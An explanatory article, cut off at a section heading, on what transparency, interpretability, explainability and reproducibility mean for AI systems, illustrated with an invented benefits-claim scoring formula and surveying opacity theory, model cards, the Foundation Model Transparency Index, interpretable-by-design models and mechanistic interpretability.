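# Transparency, interpretability, explainability and reproducibility of AI systems: what each term means, and for whom

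## Four questions about what can be known of an AI system

Transparency, interpretability, explainability and reproducibility describe what people can know about an artificial intelligence (AI) system and how well they can justify that knowledge. The system's accuracy and whether anyone should use it are separate matters. Many writers treat the four terms as synonyms, and official definitions conflict. The working definitions below distinguish the terms by linking each to a different question.

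The first question is what a person can find out about the system. Transparency is the availability of relevant information about it to someone who needs that information. The second is whether a person can follow the model. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how the model itself turns inputs into outputs. The third is why the system produced a given output. Explainability is the capacity to give a person a correct and usable answer to that question. The fourth is whether the same result would come out again. Reproducibility is the capacity to obtain it again under stated conditions.

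### A trained model, small and large

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that takes facts about a case (the inputs) and returns a number or a label (the output). Its parameters are numbers, set during training, that determine how much each input affects the output.

Suppose a city office pays out benefits and cannot check every claim by hand. It gives each claim a score:

z = −3.2 + 0.8 × missing documents + 0.5 × address changes + 1.2 × prior overpayment

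Missing documents and address changes are counts. Prior overpayment is 1 if the office has overpaid the claimant before and 0 otherwise. When z is above 0, the office flags the claim and a caseworker reviews it. The office and its formula are invented for illustration.

A claimant with two missing documents, two address changes and an earlier overpayment scores −3.2 + 1.6 + 1.0 + 1.2 = 0.6, so the office flags the claim. The standard logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts a score z into the model's estimate of the probability that a review would find something wrong, here about 0.65. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half. Someone with one missing document and nothing else scores −2.4, a probability of about 0.08, and the claim goes through without review.

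The number 0.8 came out of training, and nobody at the office picked it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes training for the common case where past examples come with known answers. Here the examples would be old claims, each with the result of its review. The learning algorithm starts with an initial set of weights (the parameters that multiply the inputs) and uses a loss function to measure how far the outputs are from the known answers. It then shifts the weights slightly in a direction that reduces the loss, and repeats. Afterwards the developers try the trained function on a test set, made up of cases they kept out of training. If it does badly, they change the set-up and train again.

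The same procedure produces neural networks. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant together, and passes the sum through another function. The benefits formula, with the logistic function at the end, is in effect one neuron. A network arranges many neurons in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next.

The benefits formula has four parameters, and anyone can check a score by hand with three multiplications and three additions. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the politics of AI governance, the most advanced language models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. Most of their arithmetic is no harder than the formula's, but no one could work through it all, and the intermediate values are not labelled with names like "missing documents".

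### Why the steps can be hidden or hard to follow

Opacity is the lack of access to, or understanding of, the steps by which a system reaches its outputs. In a 2016 paper, Jenna Burrell traced it to secrecy, lack of technical skill, and complexity beyond what a human mind can follow. All three could arise at the benefits office. It might keep the weights secret for fear that claimants would game them. It might publish the formula, but a claimant who doesn't know what a weighted sum is couldn't understand it. Or it might replace the formula with a large network that neither the claimant, the head of the office, nor the analyst who trained it could follow. Disclosure removes secrecy, and explanation can make up for missing skill, but neither does much about complexity.

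Philosophers usually start from the definition that Humphreys (2009) gave for scientific simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is *essentially* opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time, and it can disappear. Humphreys notes that this would happen if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that scientists can now only simulate.

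The definition does not specify which elements are relevant. Humphreys concedes that this varies from person to person. For example, one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step as part of the justification that another finds too trivial to count. The difficulty is worse for a benefit claim, because the claimant and the analyst want to know different things. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, therefore favours a later variant by the philosophers Durán and Formanek, in which opacity means that a person cannot survey the steps of the *justification*. Müller argues that someone who asks why their credit card application failed wants reasons as well as causes.

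Müller also sorts opacity by whom it affects. Shallow opacity affects only the people subject to a system's decisions. For example, a bank tells a customer that "the system has decided", although the bank could find out the reasons if it wanted to. Standard opacity also affects experts, who cannot say how the patterns in a trained network came about. Deep opacity is opacity that no expert could ever remove. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) makes a similar distinction between opacity that arises only for some users of an algorithm and opacity that comes from the complexity of the computation and affects all users equally.

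Even designers with full access to a network may not understand it. Stein and Raidl distinguish prediction opacity, which is not knowing which real-world patterns the trained function has encoded, from learning opacity, which is not understanding how the weights changed during training. Designers can record every weight at every step and still not understand why training went as it did. Stein and Raidl attribute this to the training process's sensitivity to the starting weights, the feedback in its updating procedure, and its sensitivity to the training data. Learning depends on all three properties, so removing them would change how such systems learn.

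Humphreys later added a concept he called representational opacity, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses. A scientist who chooses the inputs by hand knows what each one represents. A deep network builds its own intermediate quantities, which may not correspond to anything with a clear meaning in the field. A person could therefore, in principle, check every step and still not know what the steps represented.

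How permanent is this opacity? *Brokerage in the Black Box* treats opacity as intrinsic to large models and warns that access to the weights may not reveal what caused a given output. Greif more cautiously suggests in *The Meanings of Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that people might make complex algorithms more transparent, while the opacity of the models might be essential "in certain respects". Stein and Raidl say only that some sources of opacity *may* be irreducible. The more cautious claims fit the evidence better. A network is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense only if no human could ever know the relevant elements, and present difficulty in knowing them, however great, does not establish that.

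### The operational, epistemic and normative domains

Transparency, interpretability, explainability and reproducibility belong to a much larger vocabulary, which Straub, Morgan and colleagues (2022) map in *Artificial intelligence in government*. They worried that public administration, political science and computer science were each coining concepts in isolation. They gathered papers that classified AI systems in government or discussed AI in relation to it, then narrowed these down by looking for articles in leading journals, highly cited work and studies carried out with governments. They read the selected articles, picked out the concepts by hand and sorted them into three groups that an earlier scan of the literature had suggested. They ended up with 107 terms, of which 37 were core concepts and 70 were related terms.

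| Domain | What it concerns | Core concepts | Examples | A question for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | How the system runs and performs | 15 | Accuracy, efficiency, robustness | What share of faulty claims does the formula catch? |
| Epistemic | What people can know about the system | 9 | Transparency, explainability, auditability | Can an outsider check that share? |
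| Normative | What people are entitled to, and which values apply | 13 | Fairness, privacy, accountability | Should an old overpayment count against a claimant? |

A concept is epistemic if it concerns knowledge where people interact with the system. This includes what users know, believe and want to know, as well as properties of the system that affect knowledge, such as whether its workings are understandable. Operational concepts mostly translate into a number that describes performance, while epistemic concepts concern whether anyone has good grounds to believe that number.

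Straub and colleagues gave each domain a summary measure. The measure for the epistemic domain was "epistemic completeness", the degree to which data and information about a system's composition and functions match codified standards of knowledge sharing. A later version of the paper cut the list to 69 terms and renamed the measure "epistemic alignment". "Alignment" here refers to matching those standards, not to aligning AI with human values. The new name suits the definition better, because a system can match a standard that requires very little and still leave its public knowing very little.

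The measure has three levels. At the nominal level, information about the system meets the critical benchmarks, above all for transparency, but knowledge of the system is incomplete. At the dispersed level, the information exceeds those benchmarks, but some parties know much more than others. The uniform level requires that the information satisfy every epistemic standard, including reproducibility and interpretability, and that everyone affected share complete knowledge equally. Straub and colleagues compare this level to perfect information in economics, which suggests that systems will rarely reach it. They place the related-links tool on the British government's website at the dispersed level and complex autonomous weapons at the nominal level, relying partly on their own judgement. The scale combines how much people know with how evenly they share that knowledge, so a system has no obvious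 level if everyone knows the same amount about it but only slightly more than the minimum.

*A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* (Straub, Morgan and colleagues, 2023) attributes the narrowness of new AI metrics and standards for public bodies partly to a "relational problem". Key terms have no agreed definitions, the relations between concepts are unclear, and each research community keeps its own terminology. The main example is fairness, which machine learning researchers tend to reduce to a single metric while ethicists and social scientists mean something much broader. As a result, Straub, Morgan and colleagues argue, the new metrics and standards reflect only a few of the perspectives that matter. They grant that funding and corporate interests also shape what researchers study, and their position paper does not measure how much of the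 problem comes from terminology.

Their remedy is to sort the terms, deliberately without offering new definitions. A diagram in an extended abstract with the same title, by Straub, Morgan and colleagues, gives four examples for the epistemic domain, namely explainability, interpretability, reproducibility and transparency. This grouping shows what the four have in common but does little to separate them. The definitions that the 2022 paper collected from the literature do not help much either, since they describe transparency as the "understandability" of a model, and interpretability as the ability to explain, or to present something in understandable terms.

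The domains also overlap, as the framework acknowledges with the example of accountability. Some scholars regard accountability as a feature that a trustworthy system must have, while others hold that only humans can be accountable. Depending on the definition, it belongs to the operational domain, the normative domain or both. Similarly, the 2022 list places "repeatability" under reliability, an operational concept, but "replicability" under reproducibility, an epistemic one. Greif finds that the word "transparency" combines technical requirements, ethical and political demands, and epistemic norms.

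Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, raise a harder objection, based on fourteen interviews with people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking. In this field, decisions about what the data can show also involve ethical judgements. Some features of escort advertisements that serve as signs of trafficking also occur in consensual sex work. Whether such a feature is good evidence is an epistemic question, but a wrong answer puts people under surveillance. The benefits office faces the same problem on a smaller scale when it decides that a change of address may count as a warning sign. Fourteen interviews in one unusual field cannot show that epistemic and ethical judgements always occur together. They do suggest treating the domains as three sets of questions about a system, and a single design choice may raise questions from several sets at once.

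### Developers, managers and citizens

Humphreys's definition refers to a person, as do the working definitions of transparency, interpretability and explainability. Straub and colleagues name three groups that a government system is likely to affect: developers, managers and citizens. A developer builds, trains or tests the system. A manager buys it, deploys it or is responsible for it inside an organisation. Citizens include people who use the system without having built it, people subject to its decisions, and members of the public with no claim of their own at stake.

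In the benefits office, the developer is the analyst who trained the formula, the manager is the head of the office, and the citizen is the claimant with the score of 0.6. Each of the four terms requires something different for each role, because the analyst has to find faults in the formula, the head of the office has to decide whether to keep using it, and the claimant has to decide whether to object. The caseworker who opens the flagged claims is harder to place. Caseworkers had no part in building the formula, but they are responsible for what happens to a claim once it reaches them, so they fit best among the managers, where Straub and colleagues also put front-line officials.

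## Transparency: what information is made available

An organisation that promises transparency still has to decide what to release. It might describe its data, explain how it designed and trained the model, publish the trained weights, report test results, disclose that it uses a model, or release the record of a single decision. The table applies each option to the invented benefits office, whose formula flags claims for review.

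| Kind of information | What the office could release | What a reader still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A description of the old claims behind the formula | How much each input counts |
| Design and training | Why the analyst chose these three inputs and how training went | Which weights came out |
| Weights | The numbers −3.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 1.2 | Whether the flags are usually right |
| Evaluations | The share of faulty claims that the formula catches | Why it flagged a particular claim |
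| Use of AI | A notice that a model selects claims for review | How it selects them |
| Single decisions | The inputs and score for one claim | How other claimants fare |

How useful a disclosure is depends on the model. A claimant can use published weights to check a benefits score, but the weights of a large language model are useful only to people who can run and study it. A bare notice that AI is used, which some laws require, gives the least information, but a claimant who never receives one has no reason to ask for more.

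### The rule, the code and the run

The philosopher Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), divides transparency by the level at which someone knows a system.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules by which the algorithm as a whole turns an input into an output. A claimant has it if they have read and understood the benefits formula, including the threshold of 0.

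Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Programmers can write the same formula in many ways. The formula counts address changes, but a programmer has to decide how far back to count and whether moving out and back is one change or two. Creel gives an example from cosmology, where scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same mathematical model through two standard software packages. By comparing the results, they found coding errors that the field had not noticed and that they could not have found from knowing the mathematical model.

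Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Suppose the claimant with the score of 0.6 had sent in one of the two missing documents, but the post room never registered it. With the right count, the score would have been −0.2 and the claim would have gone through without review. The formula is as the office intended and the code is correct, so to find the mistake, someone has to compare the record of that run with the claimant's papers.

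Creel also places biased data under this heading. Some American courts use risk scores, partly based on prior arrests, when they set bail or pass sentence. If the police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same offence, the scores reflect that bias, and nobody can detect it by reading the algorithm or the code. "Prior overpayment" could have the same flaw if the office used to check some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Biased data only partly fits this heading, because a log of one run would contain the number of arrests but not how the police came to make them. To learn that, a reader needs a document about where the data came from.

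Each form can exist without the others. A claimant who obtains the inputs and score from the file knows something about the run but does not know the formula. An analyst with the weights of a small neural network can trace every neuron's response to a case without knowing what general rule the network has learned.

Creel deliberately leaves out secrecy and lack of skill, and considers only the opacity that skilled builders and users face. Her three forms of transparency are therefore kinds of knowledge, while the working definition treats transparency as the availability of information. The formula, the code and the log can all be published. Interpretability concerns whether a person can then understand what a large network is doing, although the computer scientist Zachary Lipton also calls that property of models "transparency".

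### Datasheets, model cards, system cards and registers

Developers and public bodies have several standard documents for releasing this information. The organisation that built or uses the system usually writes them itself.

A datasheet describes a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, modelling it on the sheets that accompany electronic components. The people who assembled the data answer questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what others should and should not use it for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. At the benefits office, the datasheet's account of collection would show that the training data leave out everyone whom caseworkers never thought worth checking, because the office knows the right answer only for claims that a caseworker once reviewed. A datasheet normally contains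 no individual records and does not describe the models that developers later train on the data.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the model card, a short document that describes a trained model. It states who built the model and when, its intended use, the data used for training and testing, the performance measures chosen, and any known ethical concerns and limits. Its most useful part is a breakdown of test results by group or condition, because a single average can hide differences between them. For example, the benefits formula might catch 70 per cent of faulty claims overall but far fewer among self-employed people. A card need not include the weights or the code, and it cannot explain an individual decision.

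In practice, many model cards contain less than the format asks for. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what 13 AI companies disclose about their main models and found that model cards and technical reports generally lack essential facts about the model itself. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for model information, which covers basics such as size and architecture.

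A system card covers both the model and the product around it, including its filters, its standing instructions and the tools it can use. AI companies also use the name for the long safety reports they publish with major new models. These typically describe tests for dangerous abilities, testers' attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and the safeguards the company added. There is no fixed template, so each company chooses which tests to report, and a card of a hundred pages or more may include very little about the training data.

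A public register lists the AI systems that a government uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened such registers in 2020. A typical entry gives the system's purpose, the data it draws on, the role of human staff and a contact. Residents can learn from a register that their government uses a system, which they cannot learn from a model card on a developer's website, but they cannot see which systems an authority failed to enter.

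The claimant whose letter went astray in the post room would need traceability, meaning records from which someone can reconstruct a particular decision, and none of these documents provide that.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic attempt to measure disclosure covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) broke transparency down into 100 indicators, such as whether the developer discloses the size of its model. Each indicator is specific enough for a scorer to decide whether a company satisfies it, and the company earns one point for each one it does. The third and latest edition, published in December 2025, sorts its indicators into three domains.

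| Domain | Examples | Indicators | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Training data, computing power, cost | 34 | 9.2 | 0 and 34 |
| Model | Architecture, abilities, risks, release | 30 | 13.8 | 5 and 28 |
| Downstream | Usage, incidents, rules for users | 36 | 17.8 | 7 and 33 |

The team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to prepare reports on their own practices. The team searched public sources for information on six others, with help from an AI agent. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 89.4 per cent of cases. The companies could reply before the scores became final. Their replies raised scores by almost ten points on average, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company put into the exercise.

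Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average company score of 41 out of 100, 17 points lower than in 2024 but four points higher than in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each.

That fall exaggerates the change in what companies disclose. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions, and the team made several of the others stricter. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point with any clear description of several of its model's abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI also entered for the first time in 2025, all with low scores. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49.

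Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the company released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Most of these companies have since replaced the models that were scored.

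Companies that publish their models' weights don't always score high on transparency. Stanford HAI calls a model open if the public can obtain its weights, and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. The five developers with open weights scored higher on average than the eight without, but three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, finished in the bottom half, while Writer, which kept its weights closed, came second.

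A company earns a point on the Index for disclosing information, which does not establish that the information is true. The company Writer earned a point for reporting that its model cost seven to eight million dollars, although Wan and colleagues themselves say that outsiders can hardly estimate such costs. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that holds it.

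A disclosure can earn a point even if readers do not understand it. Meta reported that training its model caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions by one accounting method and 0 tons by another, which counts the renewable energy Meta buys to match its electricity use. A reader who does not know the two methods could take either figure as the emissions from training.

### Why organisations withhold information

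Commercial secrecy is the most familiar reason for withholding information. Companies invest heavily in computing power and may regard the details as a competitive advantage. In the 2025 Index, only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used for their final training runs. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have recently called for openness, and argues that they could start by disclosing their compute. Companies already know how much they used, whereas a public system for reporting incidents takes time to set up.

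Companies also withhold information to reduce their legal risk. This motive is less respectable than protecting an investment through trade secrecy, because it shields the company from people who may have a valid claim against it. Developers facing copyright lawsuits have good reason to keep quiet about their training data, and a company that publishes its model's risks may help people who later sue over harm. Wan and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why companies report more about what their models can do than about what might go wrong.

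Security and privacy are stronger reasons for withholding information, but they justify leaving out details, not whole subjects. A full description of how a company protects its model weights could help a thief, yet eight of the 13 companies described their protections in enough detail to earn the point. They included Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators. The benefits office should not publish old claims, which contain people's addresses and financial details, but it can publish a datasheet about them. Openness about data is harder to reconcile with privacy when a researcher wants to reconstruct the training data exactly. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) acknowledges this tension.

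For cybersecurity and biosecurity, the same paper raises the possibility of stratified disclosure, in which an organisation gives sensitive information only to selected recipients. The Index counts only public information, because everyone can use it and the researchers can verify that it exists. A company that briefs a government safety institute thoroughly but publishes nothing would therefore get the same score as one that discloses nothing to anyone.

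The benefits office worries that claimants will game the formula. How serious this risk is depends on the input. A claimant who learns that missing documents raise the score may send them in, which is what the office wants. Claimants can't undo an earlier overpayment, so they can't game that input. But a claimant who learns that address changes count may stop reporting them, which would make the office's records less accurate. The risk of gaming is therefore a reason to keep only one of the three inputs secret, and even for that one the office could check addresses against another source.

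Companies' scores differ too widely for these pressures alone to determine what they disclose. IBM satisfied all 34 upstream indicators, while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. Wan and colleagues conclude that much depends on each organisation's own choice. That seems right, and IBM's score shows that very full disclosure is possible. But IBM put the total cost of a model in its Granite family at about 10 million dollars, and a developer that has spent far more has more to lose by revealing its methods.

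### Whether disclosure leads to knowledge

Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) challenges an assumption behind all of these instruments, that people who can see into a system can understand and govern it. The paper sets out ten limits of transparency. Some concern power. For example, a claimant might learn exactly how the formula disadvantages people who move often, and find that nobody has to respond. Others concern time, because published weights go out of date as soon as the office retrains the formula. Even experts may not learn enough by looking inside. When Google's photo app put a racist label on pictures of Black people, engineers with full access to the system could not pinpoint the fault. Ananny and Crawford would rather hold the whole arrangement of people, institutions and code accountable than look for the truth inside the algorithm.

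An organisation may also disclose so much, by accident or on purpose, that the important parts are hard to find, and individuals must then search for them. The Index offers some evidence of how hard that is. For the six companies that submitted no report, the AI agent found relevant information that the expert team had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators. The agent also missed information, and experts still had to discard material that only looked relevant. A claimant with a letter and a deadline has little chance of finding what they need if specialists with weeks to search overlook this much.

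Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, propose that companies decide what to publish, for whom, and which decisions it should inform. They cite Anthropic's reports on the misuse of its models, which the company writes for governments, security teams and other developers. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, whose disclosure recommendations the article discusses, and Allison-Hope lists it as a client, so neither is a neutral judge of those recommendations. Their advice is still sensible. It reduces the problem of too much information but doesn't help readers who have no power to act on it.

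In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher Nguyen examines how disclosure affects the people under scrutiny. We rely on experts because they understand things we do not. If they must justify themselves to the public, they may start to act only on reasons the public can follow, which wastes their expertise. For example, an experienced caseworker might sense from the pattern of a file that a claim is honest, but flag it anyway because the published checklist is easier to defend. This is an argument against making staff explain every judgement to everyone. It has less force against publishing the formula, because scrutiny does not change the formula's arithmetic.

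The best reply to Ananny and Crawford is that most people don't need to read the documents. Few investors read a company's accounts closely, but auditors and journalists do, and their findings reach everyone else. Something similar already happens with AI. Google was late in publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5. British lawmakers could see that without understanding the model, and they took the matter up because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

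Checking a document's claims is more demanding. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index published test results for their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so an auditor cannot tell how much of a good result is due to memorisation. According to Stanford HAI, only IBM gives outside parties such as auditors access to its training data. Intermediaries can make up for the public's lack of time and skill only if a company releases enough for them to test its claims.

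## Interpretability: understanding the model itself

Even when a company publishes every weight of a model, readers may be unable to follow what the model does with them. In the mid-2010s, many machine learning papers called models interpretable without defining the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) concluded that the word covered several different ideas. He distinguished understanding how a model works from having post hoc explanations, which may be useful without revealing how it works. One can seek to understand the whole model, its parts, or the algorithm that trained it.

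### Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the output in a reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, though the limits of human thinking narrow what it can mean. The benefits formula is simulatable because it is small. Its size matters more than its linear form, since a linear formula with ten thousand inputs would be harder to work through than a small neural network.

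A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the benefits formula, each missing document adds 0.8 to z. That multiplies the odds of a faulty claim (the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault) by e^0.8, or about 2.2, whatever the other two inputs are. Lipton warns against reading too much into such weights. A model may link vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include signs of old age or weak immunity. The weight of 0.5 on address changes could shrink if the analyst added the claimant's age, because young people tend to move more often.

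Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training algorithm. Analysts usually fit a formula of this kind by logistic regression, which provably has a single best set of weights, except in special cases such as when two inputs always rise and fall together. Two analysts using the same past claims would therefore arrive at the same formula.

Suppose the office replaces the formula with a neural network of ten million weights that reads the whole claim file. Even if each weight entered only one multiplication, a person doing one a second would need about 116 days of nonstop work to reproduce a single score. The inputs would still make sense, because they are words on a page, but the intermediate values would have no names. Training would also offer fewer guarantees, because different starting weights can produce networks that are equally accurate overall but flag different claimants,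 and developers cannot prove in advance that training will succeed on a new problem.

Lipton rejects the general claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, because linear models often need inputs that experts have heavily processed to perform as well. If an input is hard to understand, its weight explains little.

Later surveys changed Lipton's scheme. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats a simulatable model as automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is not always true. If the office renamed its three inputs A, B and C, a claimant could still calculate the score without knowing what any part of it meant. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean understanding how a model produces an output, whereas Lipton used it for understanding how training produces the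 model.

### Testing interpretability on people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain something to people or present it in a form they can understand. This is broader than the working definition because an explanation from a separate method would also count. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought researchers relied too much on knowing interpretability when they saw it. Their more useful contribution was a scheme with three levels of evaluation for testing whether a model or an explanation is interpretable.

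| Level | Who takes part | What researchers test | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing the real task | Whether the work improves | Do caseworkers overturn more mistaken flags when they can see the formula? |
| Human-grounded | People, often without expertise, doing a simplified task | Whether they understand the model or explanation | Can volunteers predict which of ten invented claims the formula flags? |
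| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formal stand-in for interpretability | Does the formula use fewer inputs than its rival? |

Counting a model's inputs is easy, but the count is informative only if experiments have shown that people cope better with fewer inputs. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a human-grounded test that measured simulatability by how often people correctly answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. For decomposability, the researchers asked people how the formula behaves when one variable changes within a range. A claimant could take a similar test on the benefits formula by working out the score for one missing document and one address change (−1.9) and whether a second address change would trigger a review (no).

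### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should from the start build models people can follow. A separate explanation cannot match a black box everywhere, because an explanation that did could replace it. The right design depends on the field. A model might use few inputs, or obey a rule that experts consider necessary, such as never lowering the score when more documents are missing.

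Developers can make simplicity part of the training objective. For a list of if-then rules, the algorithm looks for the list that minimises:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search can be very hard because the number of possible lists is enormous, but the CORELS algorithm solved it in under a minute for data on repeat arrests in Broward County, Florida. Its list predicts an arrest within two years for males aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

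According to Rudin, this list is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use and that draws on more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. The comparison is a good argument against buying COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence on whether complexity improves accuracy, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning. Rudin notes that its documentation suggests an interpretable model, which people cannot follow because the owner keeps it secret.

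Rudin claims more broadly that interpretable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared inputs. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team more than the choice of algorithm did, because it let them find and correct errors in the data and train better models.

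Later comparisons support a limited version of this claim. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results for seven datasets as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. On three of them, logistic regression came within 0.04 of XGBoost, a black-box method that combines many decision trees. On another, it scored 0.36 against XGBoost's 0.97, although a single decision tree reached 0.93. XNNTab, a neural network built to use readable features, beat XGBoost or came within 0.02 of it on six of the seven. Its developers ran the comparison, so independent tests would be more convincing. Rudin would also object that analysts cannot improve a fixed dataset after reading the model.

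Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 set-ups of interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting a number, the best methods were explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate learned curve for each input, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. For sorting cases into two groups, as the benefits office does, no method was consistently best. Methods that explicitly sought small models took much longer to train. Billa and colleagues compared interpretable models only with one another, so their results do not show whether black boxes are more accurate. They cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues that found strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, although it focused on models that add up the effects of separate inputs.

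Rudin is therefore right that a trade-off is not inevitable, but a developer cannot assume that a particular simple model will be accurate enough. Her more modest policy proposal, which fits this evidence well, would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are on the same task.

### Do visible models help people catch mistakes?

One attraction of a simple model is that its users should notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments on 3,800 participants recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some had a model with two inputs and others a model with eight. Within each group, some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Every group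 saw the same prediction for almost all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. People who could see the two-input model guessed its predictions best. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

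The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups stayed about equally close to the model's prediction. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median, gave similar results.

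The other two experiments suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartments. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with visible weights corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the odd apartments, and for them the harmful effect of visible weights essentially disappeared. A benefits office that shows caseworkers its formula would do well to highlight unusual claims too.

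These results are dated in one respect, since the participants used small linear models and had no professional stake in the outcome. Bell and colleagues (2022) reached similar conclusions in a newer paper, *It's Just Not That Simple*, which studied two public policy settings. They found that people may understand black-box models as well as supposedly interpretable ones, and suggested that extra information about a model can confuse its users. Neither study tested large language models, where even experts need special methods to find out what the weights do.

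### Recovering a network's mechanism

Nobody knows how to write a large language model as a short list of rules, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse engineer the trained network. Elhage and colleagues compared this to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). Researchers describe the network's mechanism in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as a text being about tax. A circuit is a group of connected features or neurons that together perform an identifiable step.

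A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas could first identify the state as Texas, then name its capital, Austin. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found small sets of neurons responsible for steps like these and altered the model's answers by changing those neurons' activity. For a simpler task, making a verb agree with its subject, about 100 neurons were enough to control what the model did.

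For years most researchers thought single neurons were too muddled to study. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading concepts across them. To untangle the concepts, researchers trained a second model called a sparse autoencoder. It approximates the activity x of a layer as a sum:

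x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b and each d are fixed patterns of activity, and each f is the strength of one pattern for a given text. Training penalises poor approximations and discourages using many patterns at once, so most strengths are zero for any one text. Each pattern is a candidate feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. Nobody could keep track of that many features, even if each had a clear label.

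Mechanistic research has therefore changed what "interpretability" means. A model is simulatable if a person can follow it. In mechanistic work, a researcher needs only to recover the mechanism, usually one part at a time, with help from software and often AI agents. This is closer to decomposability, except that researchers look for meaningful parts after training instead of requiring developers to build them in. A claimant benefits only if the researcher shares the findings.

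### The return to single neurons

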